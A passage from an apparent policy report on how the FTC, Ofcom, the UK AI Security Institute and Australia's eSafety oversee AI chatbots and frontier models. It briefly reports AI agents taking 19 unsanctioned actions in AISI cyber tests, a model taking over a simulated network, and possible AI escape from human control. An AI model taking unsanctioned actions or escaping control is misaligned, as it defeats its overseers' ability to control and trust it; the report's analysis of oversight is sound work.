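The FTC had alleged that Rytr's tool could generate detailed reviews with no relation to what the user had typed, and that some customers had produced hundreds or thousands of reviews. To settle the case, Rytr agreed not to offer any service for generating reviews. In December 2025 the commission, by then two Republicans, Ferguson and Mark Meador, cancelled the settlement with Rytr's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites legal grounds as well as the president's instruction. Precedent allows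 the agency to hold a toolmaker responsible for a customer's deception in at least three situations: the company supplied deceptive marketing material, the product is inherently deceptive, or the company knew or had reason to know that the customer would use it to deceive. The commissioners found that the complaint, which did not allege that anyone had published a false review, fitted none of these.

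This was probably both the president's decision and the FTC's. The Action Plan prompted the review and supplied one of the reasons, but the legal argument came largely from Ferguson's dissent 15 months earlier, when a Democratic president was in office. The agency also left other AI cases in place. The law firm Proskauer describes the result as a narrower view of the FTC's authority rather than a general retreat, and cites an order the agency finalised in February 2025 against DoNotPay, which had advertised an "AI lawyer".

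That narrower view is a problem for frontier oversight whoever controls the agency. Christopher Mufarrige, the FTC's consumer protection director, said the law doesn't allow the agency to condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner" (FTC). But frontier oversight is largely about what people could do with a model. A model that can break into a corporate network can also help the network's owner find weaknesses, so the model isn't inherently harmful, and its developer may have no reason to suspect any particular customer. Under the reasoning in Rytr, the FTC would find it very hard to act against such a model before someone misused it, unless Congress passed a new law.

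In the second case, the president told the FTC how to interpret its statute. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, gave the agency 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. IAPP's *A View from DC*, from an association of privacy professionals, notes that earlier White Houses had avoided ordering the FTC to adopt specific policies, though they sometimes hinted strongly. The agency published a proposal on 1 July 2026, two days after the *Slaughter* ruling and almost four months after the deadline. Presidential control doesn't seem to have made this commission especially fast, even though only two members had to agree.

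Under the proposal, the FTC could treat an AI company as deceptive if it secretly steered its model's answers towards an ideological goal instead of what users asked for or would reasonably expect (Arnold & Porter, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). Part of this could be useful, because a developer that hid a political bias in its model would be misleading its customers, and finding the bias would require the FTC to test the model or examine its training. However, officials would have to decide which answers are ideological and which are accurate while working for a president with strong opinions on the subject. Ferguson said that public comments would help the agency write a final policy that "advances President Donald Trump's goal" of American dominance in AI (FTC).

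The commission approved the proposal 2–0, so the published objections came from outside. TechFreedom (2026) had already warned in March that none of the FTC's AI consumer protection cases appeared to have produced a ruling on the merits, which left the agency with no settled law to summarise. The International Center for Law & Economics told the FTC that its discussion of state laws was so brief it might mislead companies and courts. A commissioner from the other party might have made similar criticisms before the vote, when they could still have changed the text.

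### What the ruling changes

When Trump dismissed Slaughter and Bedoya, FTC Chairman Ferguson said he had "no doubts" about the president's authority to do so and that the agency would continue to protect consumers and police anticompetitive behaviour (FTC). It has broadly done so. With only Republican commissioners left, the agency sent out its chatbot inquiry, prepared for the TAKE IT DOWN Act and opened the complaints site on time. The inquiry covered Snap, whose AI chatbot Slaughter had pursued before her dismissal, so the agency kept working on at least that concern. Duane Morris' *US Supreme Court Invalidates For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) expects little short-term effect, because the two current commissioners already tended to share the president's priorities.

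The longer-term effects could be larger. Debevoise's *Supreme Court Clarifies Presidential Removal Authority* (2026) points out that presidents may now prefer to leave the minority party's seats empty. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts bigger policy swings when the presidency changes hands. These swings would make it harder for the FTC to keep AI specialists, who take years to recruit and train. The ruling also removes one reason to give oversight of frontier AI to the FTC rather than to an ordinary government department, whose head the president could always dismiss.

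Any federal agency that could license frontier models, fine their developers or sue them would exercise executive power, so after *Slaughter* Congress probably can't protect the agency's leaders from dismissal, just as it can't protect the FTC's. Staff may also be vulnerable. Gorsuch notes that a 2026 rule opened the way to removing civil service protection from tens of thousands more jobs that involve making or influencing policy. Those might include the jobs of evaluators whose test results could delay a model's release.

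Congress still has some ways to limit presidential control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present before an agency acts, or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party. For an AI regulator, these rules would do more to stop a president from misusing the agency than to make it act. A president who wanted no regulation could leave enough seats empty that the commission couldn't act.

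Another option is to separate testing from enforcement. The majority left open the possibility of independent bodies that exercise no executive power, and cited an earlier case that distinguished suing companies from gathering information for Congress. Congress might therefore be able to create an independent institute that evaluates frontier models and publishes its findings, much as AISI does in the UK, while an agency under the president decides how to respond. The institute's legal position would be weaker if it could force developers to hand over unreleased models, because Roberts counted the FTC's investigations of businesses among its executive powers.

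## Ofcom, Grok and the extension of the Online Safety Act to chatbots

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 gave Ofcom a much broader job than the TAKE IT DOWN Act gave the FTC. Ofcom judges how a whole service manages risk, and it can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In January 2026 it opened a case involving Grok, a chatbot from the frontier AI developer xAI, but soon found that it could pursue only part of what had gone wrong.

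### Sexual images on X

xAI's chatbot is called Grok. People could use it as a standalone service or on Elon Musk's social network X, where Grok had an account that users could prompt. In late 2025, reports emerged that users were getting Grok to "undress" women and children in photographs, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Large numbers of realistic fake images then spread on X without the consent of the people in them.

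Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in the UK. X replied on time. On 12 January, Ofcom (2026) announced a formal investigation, and by 15 January X said it had put measures in place to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom may deserve some credit for that, but public outrage was probably pushing X in the same direction.

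Ofcom opened the case because of what it called "deeply concerning reports", and neither its announcement nor its case page includes a count of the images. At a parliamentary hearing in October, Sir Ian Cheshire, who became Ofcom's chair in 2026, asked, "What did Grok actually do with nudification?" He said Ofcom did not know until the investigation, and "it just appeared" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

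The Act is meant to make companies consider such problems earlier. A platform must update its risk assessment before it makes any significant change to its service, and one question in the case is whether X did so. A platform that adds a powerful image generator, for example, must first consider what people might do with it. This duty is the closest the Act comes to a check before release, but the platform does the assessment itself and doesn't need Ofcom's approval to go ahead.

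### Which chatbots the Act covers

Ofcom was investigating X but not xAI, which had made Grok. CREATe, a UK research centre, remarks that seeing why takes more than a superficial understanding of the Act. Ofcom (2026) explained its reasons on 3 February.

The Act covers search services, services that publish pornography, and "user-to-user" services, where people share material with one another. A chatbot that is none of these is outside the Act, however many people use it.

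Even when the Act covers a chatbot, its duties on illegal content apply only to material that users share with each other or come across through search results. Ofcom treats AI-generated material that users share like anything else they post, so the duties apply if a man asks Grok on X for a sexual image of a colleague and the picture appears in a public thread. X must take proportionate steps to keep such images off the site and must remove them quickly once it knows about them.

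If he instead makes the same request privately to a standalone chatbot that draws the picture using only its own model, nobody else on the service can see the result, and the duties on illegal content don't apply. If the image is pornographic, the provider needs effective age checks, which might stop a child from seeing it but wouldn't protect the colleague. Giving the chatbot web search would make it a search service, but a picture it drew without searching would still generally be outside those duties. If the provider let users share their pictures with one another, the same pictures from the same model would come within the Act.

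*The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, questions whether the output of a chatbot that the platform itself controls counts as content that triggers the safety duties. If it doesn't, a company's own chatbot could be partly unregulated even on a regulated site.

Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks, and it did not say that the company was entirely outside its powers. On the same day the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened an investigation into X and xAI. It planned to examine how the companies had developed and deployed Grok, and whether they had built in safeguards against harmful images. In this case, the data protection regulator could examine the model's development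 further than Ofcom could.

Ofcom had run into a similar limit before. By January 2026 it had investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six fines, including one against an AI nudification site for lacking robust age checks. The FTC's warnings to "nudify" sites concerned missing removal forms. Both agencies relied on rules that the sites had apparently broken, but those rules had little to do with the harm to the people in the pictures.

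### Nine months of investigation

Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information in the week after it opened the case, and kept sending more. In February it also announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices run by Ofcom, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Such an audit lets a regulator see what the product does for an ordinary user without relying on the company's description. The audit was the closest Ofcom came to model evaluation in the case, though its researchers were testing a finished product from outside, whereas AISI's staff often work with a model before its release.

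On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, setting aside the questions about children's safety without making findings. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that its evidence had revealed a fault in X's age checks that, under certain conditions, let accounts X had not verified as belonging to adults see pornography behind the age gate. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation, and X fixed it immediately when Ofcom raised it.

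This was a useful result for children on X, and Ofcom got it without a fine or a court case. Agencies are likely to get such results in fields they know well, and Ofcom has worked extensively on age checks for pornography. Ofcom had reached no provisional decision on the questions Grok had raised after nine months. It must set out its provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision. Ofcom had warned in February that such investigations typically take months, and a fair process justifies some delay when the possible fine is a tenth of a company's revenue. But the final decision may well concern a version of Grok that nobody uses any more.

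Separately, Ofcom had accepted commitments from X in May on illegal hate and terrorist material. On the day it narrowed the Grok case, Ofcom (2026) announced that it had received X's first quarterly report. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, X was reviewing user-reported material faster than before, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X was removing illegal material. Regular reports to a regulator that reads them and raises concerns might suit frontier developers too. They work best when both sides can count something, such as the hours it takes to review a post, but nobody has an equally simple measure of whether a model is safe.

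Cheshire told MPs that X had changed its behaviour, and that even Meta was "engaging with us" despite having sued Ofcom three times. That week, Ofcom's head of legal was one of two lawyers in court against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. Cheshire saw this as a sign that the companies were taking the regulator seriously. That is probably right, but it also suggests they might fight hard against an order about an unreleased model.

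### A new power for ministers

Before the Grok scandal, on 3 December 2025, the technology secretary told a committee of MPs that ministers would look at how to regulate chatbots. The scandal seems to have sped this up. Within a month of Ofcom's February statement, the government had proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers bring standalone chatbots under the Online Safety Act. The bill became law on 29 April 2026.

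The amendment gave ministers the power to impose duties on AI companies through regulations, but imposed none itself. The regulations can rewrite parts of the Online Safety Act, which makes this what British lawyers call a Henry VIII power. In their *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the Home Office, the Ministry of Justice and the technology department argued that they didn't yet have the evidence to write detailed duties, and that waiting for another suitable bill would be too slow. They also promised that the power would not lead to "a major departure" from the existing approach. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but normally cannot amend them.

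This is a sensible way to regulate a technology that changes quickly, and it could be a model for frontier oversight, but it leaves a lot to the government of the day. The new power covers any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is a tiny part of the service, so ministers will have to decide which services to exempt and where to set any thresholds. They may also regulate services based abroad if people in the UK can use them and they pose a material risk of significant harm in the UK. Without this provision, the power would not cover most of the leading chatbots.

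The same Act changed the criminal law on sexual deepfakes. As the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) explains, it requires platforms and search services to deal with reported intimate images within 48 hours, the same deadline as in the United States. It also makes it a crime to make or supply tools for generating child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images. The government wanted to catch AI models specially adapted to produce abuse images, which the law had previously missed. The UK has in effect banned certain models through criminal law, using a definition that depends on what someone made or adapted the model to do. That definition is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model that happens to be good at something dangerous.

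On 8 December 2026, about three weeks before a progress report to Parliament was due, the ministers set out how they intended to use their new power. They opened a consultation that runs until 26 January 2027 and asks how, rather than whether, to close the gap in the law, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). They propose a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee and plan to put regulations before Parliament in 2027.

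The proposals go well beyond chatbots. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) lists image, video and audio generators and "tools that act on a user's behalf", which would include AI agents that can send emails or buy things. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) adds code generators. Providers would have to assess how likely their services are to produce illegal material and make that less likely. Ofcom could investigate and fine those that don't.

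### Illegal content and dangerous capabilities

The harms ministers have in mind are child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, fraud, terrorist content, and material that encourages suicide or self-harm. Hacking and biological weapons aren't on the list. The proposals also don't cover whether a model could deceive its developer, whether someone could steal it, or how a company's own staff use it before release. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated corporate network, but Ofcom could have done little about this under these duties, because a model's hacking ability is not illegal content.

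The rules would still improve on the existing Act. Creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent became a crime in February 2026, and the new Act adds it to the "priority offences", the serious crimes that regulated services must work hardest to prevent. If ministers apply the same duty to image generators, a provider would have to try to stop its model from making such images, even in a private window. Ofcom would then have to judge whether the provider's safeguards worked, so its staff would need to know how users get round a model's refusals, how often they succeed, and whether the company's tests would have caught them. AISI's staff ask similar questions about more dangerous requests.

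Ministers may use the power to reduce the risk from illegal AI-generated content, and also the risk from people using AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences, which include terrorism. The second purpose could take Ofcom further. Read broadly, it covers a chatbot that helps a terrorist make a weapon, whether or not any single answer would be illegal content by itself. Ofcom could ask a frontier developer what it had done to prevent such help, and to answer honestly the developer would have to describe much of its testing for dangerous capabilities. The second purpose also suits agents better than wording about content does, because an agent could empty someone's bank account without showing anybody an illegal post.

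This is a possible reading of the law, but the government has not proposed it. It would also leave out most of the oversight of frontier models. The power concerns internet services, so it would probably not cover a model that a company used only for its own research. Regulations could give Ofcom powers to demand information from AI companies, but only for purposes connected with the new duties. Ofcom would also still need someone who could tell whether an alarming chatbot answer about a pathogen would actually be useful to a terrorist.

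The power lets ministers copy the existing Act's duties about illegal content, but not its separate duties to protect children from legal material such as pornography or content about eating disorders. Ministers are planning other restrictions for children, including a ban on sexual chatbot interactions with minors and compulsory breaks for users under 18, according to The News International. A company with a general-purpose chatbot may soon have to follow several sets of UK rules, hardly any of which will address the dangers of the model itself.

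### Staff, research and fees

Cheshire told MPs that Ofcom had 450 people who were not there before its new online safety duties, and that they had spent about a year and a half writing codes of practice. If Ofcom's total staff is still close to the 1,350 that its chief executive gave at an earlier hearing, online safety accounts for about a third of it. The FTC has no comparable staff for the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

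Many of these people have been writing codes, which set out the measures that will satisfy the law. Ofcom can't easily enforce a duty until it has written a code for it. In an open letter about generative AI, sent before the first duties took effect, Ofcom gave examples of such measures, including naming a person accountable for compliance. This is sensible for any large company, including a frontier developer, and takes very little knowledge of AI to write or enforce. In a code for chatbots, the sections on how a provider should test its safeguards will be harder, and Ofcom will have to write them if the December proposals become law.

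Ofcom has some technical capacity of its own, including an Online Safety Technology Lab. The watermark-removal tests showed that its staff can take a safety measure that companies recommend and check how robust it is. Such checks would be valuable in frontier oversight, and the audit of Grok called for similar ones. In both cases, however, the staff could work with material available to ordinary users, and a failed test did not put anyone in danger.

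Ofcom's largest advantage may be in social research. Its *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children were well ahead of adults, about two-thirds of whom use chatbots, and that both groups were turning to them for companionship. On the same day in November, Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions and what they could mean for online safety. A frontier AI regulator would want some of this knowledge, since a model that millions of people confide in could manipulate them. But a survey can only describe models that people already use, and finding out what an unreleased model can do remains AISI's work in the UK.

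Ofcom may have less trouble with funding than the FTC, which depends on Congress for its budget. The Online Safety Act makes regulated companies pay fees to Ofcom, and the new power lets ministers extend those fees to AI services. Frontier developers could then pay for the specialists who supervise them, at salaries that a government department might struggle to justify. This could also make Ofcom more attentive to the companies that fund it, although Meta's three lawsuits suggest that relations can be hostile even when a company pays fees.

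Ofcom's next recruits may not work on AI. Cheshire said that Ofcom was asking for more resources for online safety, "particularly with the social media ban", the government's plan to keep younger children off social networks. He told the committee that more than 80% of 11- to 16-year-olds use social media and that enforcing a ban would take years of continuous work. He also said that Ofcom should consider asking for more powers when it reaches the limits of the Act. That is roughly what happened with chatbots, and the new powers were for more of the work Ofcom already did.

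## How Ofcom and the AI Security Institute divide the work

Ofcom's powers under the Online Safety Act concern content. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models but has no legal powers over developers. Ofcom can't obtain an unreleased model for AISI to test, and no law requires Ofcom to act on what AISI finds.

### Access by agreement

The government set up AISI in November 2023. In July 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then housed AISI, reported that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, secured access agreements with the major developers and grown to over 100 technical staff (DSIT, 2026). Those agreements depend on goodwill, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* points out that changing this would take legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

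Anthropic's voluntary cooperation was enough for AISI to test Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

In September, AISI could no longer count on companies' goodwill for early access to new models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on the first of the month without giving it to AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, AISI had never before missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), *White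 House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies." An executive order in June had already provided for the US government to preview certain models before any other partner, on a voluntary basis, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes.

The White House had reversed its position by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, apparently counting from Politico's report. By then Mythos 5.1 had been out for almost six weeks.

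The episode weakens the Tony Blair Institute's case for keeping AISI out of regulation. Although AISI had never fined anyone, it lost access because a foreign government objected.

### Still not a regulator

AISI has gained no legal powers since. According to media reports cited by the Tony Blair Institute, an earlier government was drafting a bill to make developers' voluntary safety commitments binding and to turn AISI into an arm's-length body, further from ministers' control, but no such law followed.

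The question arose again in August 2026, after AISI disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs of its own cyber tests. AISI found no real-world harm. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation. In October Narayan told developers that they should not release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks. This was a request, since the announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), contained no new powers for AISI.

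The following month, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that "AISI is not a regulator." The report lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including that there is no legal right to test a model, no independent check on developers' safety claims, and no power to halt a release.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing in a BBC interview. He argued that the US and China dominate frontier development, and that Britain could lose access to their technology if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The September episode gives this some support. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, so a British law about models on sale in the UK wouldn't have covered it, and a broader law would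 have forced the company to choose between the British and US governments. But AISI didn't get the model under the voluntary system either. The Online Safety Act also already binds foreign companies with British users, and X still operates in the UK despite its disputes with regulators.

### What Ofcom and AISI share

In its AI strategy for 2026/27, Ofcom says it works closely with AISI "to support knowledge exchange around shared interests including AI safety". It also works with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, to follow the development of technical standards. Ofcom represents the UK at the International Telecommunication Union and sits on a European committee that writes standards for the security of AI in telecoms. The standards work is useful but fairly slow, and it mostly concerns networks.

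Ofcom and AISI don't appear to have published a memorandum of understanding, a staff exchange scheme or the results of any joint test, though they may have private arrangements. Ofcom's partnership with three other regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum is much more visible, and the Forum publishes a yearly work plan.

A memorandum could settle whether AISI may pass a developer's confidential test results to Ofcom, which might then fine the developer. If AISI is allowed to share them, developers will probably show it less, so it has an obvious reason to keep its distance from Ofcom. But without those results, Ofcom could spend months investigating a weakness that AISI already knows about.

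Ofcom and AISI do have some subjects in common. Ofcom polices fraud and child sexual abuse material, and when AISI got its present name in February 2025, the technology secretary said its concerns included the use of AI for both crimes, as well as for cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons (Kyle (2025)). AISI also has years of practice at getting round safeguards, so the two could naturally work together on testing chatbots' safeguards against these two harms. That would be easier to agree on than sharing secrets about unreleased models.

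Ofcom and AISI might also work together indirectly, through private auditors. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set requirements for British firms that test AI systems, and the national accreditation service to certify the firms that meet them. Ofcom plans to engage with the same industry and sees possible opportunities for auditing AI systems against specific regulatory requirements. Ofcom could then rely on tests built on AISI's methods without AISI becoming an enforcer, though nobody has announced such an arrangement.

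### The Mythos letter

The best public example of cooperation came on 21 April 2026, about a week after AISI published its results on Claude Mythos Preview, when Ofcom wrote to telecoms companies and other operators of essential services that it oversees. In *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Ofcom's infrastructure director, Black (2026), told them to assess the security risks from frontier models, take action and follow the NCSC's advice. The telecoms version, reprinted in full in ISPreview's *Ofcom Asks UK Telecoms Providers to Assess Security Risks of Frontier AI* (2026), also pointed companies to the government's security code for their industry. Ofcom promised to check on their progress.

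Ofcom says it coordinated with AISI and the NCSC. AISI had tested the model, the NCSC knew how to defend a network, and Ofcom had legal authority over the recipients of its letter. Under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, Ofcom can penalise a provider that neglects its security duties or direct the provider to take interim steps (Ofcom's *Draft revised general statement of policy under section 105Y*). Ofcom sent the letter about a week after the test result, which is quick for government.

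AISI's finding about Mythos lost some precision as others passed it on. Black wrote that AISI had found the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than any it had assessed before. Six days earlier, in their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), ministers had written that AISI found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence". The two phrases may refer to different parts of AISI's work, but a telecoms manager who read both letters would have struggled to tell how worried to be. A regulator that depends on another body's tests still needs staff who can read the results closely.

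The letter is also poor evidence for transfer. It came from the infrastructure side of Ofcom and relied on security law, so Ofcom could have sent it without the Online Safety Act. In it, Ofcom put the work on the companies that an attacker might target and asked nothing of Anthropic.

Ofcom's infrastructure role may bring it closer to frontier AI than its content role does. Ofcom is preparing for new responsibilities over data centres under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In October the Cabinet Office said it would consider using the same regime to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, including cases where an autonomous system escapes human control. It hasn't said who would receive the reports.

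### The July 2026 reorganisation

Until July 2026, the science and technology department was responsible for both AISI and the Online Safety Act. Then the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department. AISI, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Online safety went to the culture department, and science and innovation went to the business department.

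The government argued in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, that technology is a foundation of the whole economy rather than a separate sector. It also argued that the old boundaries between print, broadcasting and social media have disappeared, so one department should oversee media, telecoms and online safety. It wanted AI at the centre of government to speed up adoption and growth. The fact sheet gives no safety reason for moving AISI, which seems to have moved with the rest of the AI portfolio.

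The Institute for Government, a British think tank, called the change a mistake. Dunlop argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the old department made sense because it could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's digital services. The department had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up. Breaking up a department can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included, and three departments with wider briefs would find it harder to coordinate. The AI minister now works across two departments, neither of which runs the government's digital service or its in-house team of AI developers.

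Some of that disruption may already have reached AISI. In September, Byrne (2026) complained to its director in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that MPs had asked for a meeting in July, waited almost two months for a reply, and were then offered a date when they would be away. The summer holidays alone could explain this. But on 30 November, the foot of the page where AISI's directors posted their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still placed AISI in the abolished department.

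There is a decent case for the online safety half of the change. *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, from the defence and security think tank RUSI, points out that the old department had to attract investment from big technology companies while also confronting them about harm on their services, and that investment often took priority. The culture department has less reason to court these companies. The change may have the opposite effect on AISI, which now shares the centre of government with a new AI Taskforce whose job includes unlocking growth from AI.

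Ofcom and AISI have mainly lost a shared secretary of state, who could have told them to run a joint programme and funded it. That loss is easy to exaggerate, since they seem to have had no public agreement even when they shared a department. The new departments can also choose to cooperate, as they did on the October announcement, which the Cabinet Office, AISI, the NCSC and the culture department issued jointly.

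### One chatbot and two dangerous answers

Suppose a Californian company launches a chatbot in the UK. It answers only from its own model, without searching the web, and doesn't let users share anything with one another. A student in Leeds asks it about hurting herself, and it encourages her. Another user asks for help breaking into a telecoms company's network, and it writes working code.

Once the chatbot is public, staff at either body can test it by using it, much as Ofcom planned to do with Grok. Before release, only AISI can test it, and only if the company agrees. AISI would probably look hard for the attack code but might not look for the answer about self-harm, which is further from the security risks it concentrates on.

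Ofcom might then want to see the company's safety tests. Today it can't demand them, because this chatbot falls outside the Online Safety Act. AISI can ask for them, but the company can refuse. If the planned chatbot regulations take effect, Ofcom should be able to demand records of how the company assessed the risk of illegal encouragement to self-harm. It would have no similar ground for demanding the company's hacking test results.

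The same division would apply to fines. Under the new regulations, Ofcom could fine the company for failing to reduce the risk of the first answer, but only if such an answer would be illegal. Advice on hiding injuries from a parent might be harmful but legal, in which case the new duties probably wouldn't cover it. The police could pursue the person who carried out the attack, and Ofcom could fine the telecoms company if weak security had let the attacker in, but Ofcom could not fine the developer whose chatbot wrote the code.

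If AISI had discovered the model's hacking ability a month before launch, it could have warned the developer, ministers and the NCSC, and Ofcom could have written to the telecoms companies again. Neither body could have delayed the launch. If the developer had kept the model for its own engineers, AISI might never have heard of it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak controls on such internal use as one of its ten gaps, and neither Ofcom's current duties nor the ones ministers are planning would close it.

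## Australia's eSafety Commissioner and the makers of AI companions

Ofcom can't yet demand the safety records of a chatbot that talks privately to one user at a time, but eSafety already has a similar power. In October 2025, eSafety used it to question four companies that make AI companions, which are chatbots marketed as friends, confidants or romantic partners. The FTC sent out its own questions about chatbots a month earlier but doesn't appear to have published the answers. eSafety published a long summary in March 2026, so outsiders can judge how much a content regulator learns about AI models by questioning companies.

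### The questions

The Australian government has issued Basic Online Safety Expectations, and eSafety can order an online service to explain how it meets them. *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies* (Gordon and Levitan, 2025) sets out what these expectations mean for generative AI. As far as reasonably practicable, a provider should keep unlawful and harmful material out of its training data, and detect and block prompts that would produce such material. It should also review safety while designing the system and again after release.

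On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent notices to Character Technologies (Character.AI), Glimpse.AI (Nomi), Chai Research (Chai) and Chub AI. It warned that a company that failed to comply could face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. Character.AI reportedly had nearly 160,000 monthly users in Australia.

The questions were fairly technical. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, each company had to give the name, version and origin of every AI model it used, and say how it kept child sexual abuse material, self-harm material and pornography out of the training data, the users' prompts and the model's replies. It also had to give the error rate of each tool it used for this. eSafety asked about age checks, the number of safety staff, and red-teaming, in which testers look for weaknesses by trying to make a model produce output it shouldn't.

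### What the companies disclosed

The table gives the main answers, which cover July to September 2025. "New" abuse material is material that isn't yet in any database of known images, so a company can't find it by matching files.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated, out of 7 staff | None dedicated |
| Share of models that were its own | 33% | 44% | 17% | None |
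| Prompt filters for new abuse material | All models | 33% of models, and none on 22% | 67% of models | 56% of models, by keyword only |
| Output checks for new abuse material | All relevant models | All relevant models it hosted itself | 50% of models | None |
| Red-teaming | All models in use | All models in use | Some models | Some models |

eSafety published percentages rather than the number of models, and the numbers behind them may be very small. Nomi's figures would fit a total of six models, in which case "50%" means three.

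Most of these companies relied heavily on models made by others. Two-thirds of Nomi's models were commercial ones it used without further training, and all of Chub AI's came from people who had adapted a model and shared it publicly. Such a company may not know what data its models were trained on. eSafety still holds it responsible for filtering prompts and replies, which seems right, since only the company can see the conversation.

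Every company except Chub AI also used its customers' conversations to train its models further. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi said they screened this data for abuse material and self-harm, and Character.AI and Chai said they also screened it for pornography. Chub AI had done its own training on 56% of its models, but reported checking the training data for new abuse material for only 11% of them and for self-harm for none.

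Some of the answers about enforcement were worse. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly asked for child sexual abuse material. Chai took no action when it found users below its own minimum age. Chub AI had blocked its explicit companions in Australia, but when Australians searched for some of them, it told them that the law restricted the content and added "Please use a VPN" (a tool that hides which country a user is in).

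eSafety was right to ask whether the companies' safeguards worked, but these were the weakest answers it got, and it could compare almost none of them. Chub AI had no error rates for its tools. Nomi had stopped recording some error rates and didn't know others. Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI said that its monitoring didn't produce an error rate, though it did measure how much harmful material its classifiers (programs that sort text or images into categories) caught and missed.

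eSafety could not fill the gap because it ran no technical tests of its own. Companies have to answer truthfully, and eSafety published their answers without commenting on how effective their tools were. Its account of Nomi also contradicts itself. Nomi left 17% of its models without output checks for self-harm material according to one passage, but 83% according to the description of a chart. This is probably a drafting error, but it concerns one of the main findings, and readers can't tell which figure is correct.

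### What the companies changed

Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed its chat feature for those under 18. It also said it was developing a way to detect distress in a conversation. Nomi promised better age checks and gave every companion a hidden instruction to reject sexual material about children and encouragement of self-harm. Chai replaced free chat in Australia with a subscription on 8 March 2026. Chub AI withdrew from the country.

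eSafety presented these changes as following from its notices. That is plausible for some of them, but other pressures were at work. The FTC was questioning Character Technologies over the same period. Chai's change came the day before new Australian rules on age-restricted material took full effect. And eSafety's own report dates Chub AI's withdrawal to 1 October 2025, about two weeks before the notice. Perhaps eSafety had been in touch with the company earlier, or perhaps Chub AI was responding to something else.

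Industry drafted the codes that took effect on 9 March 2026, and eSafety enforces them. A companion that can produce sexually explicit, very violent or self-harm material must confirm that users are adults before giving them access to that material, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*. A company that doesn't follow a direction from eSafety to comply with a code can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The inquiry therefore gave eSafety a record of four companies' weaknesses shortly before it could punish some of them, and eSafety said it would use that record in its enforcement.

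### "Nudify" services and Hugging Face

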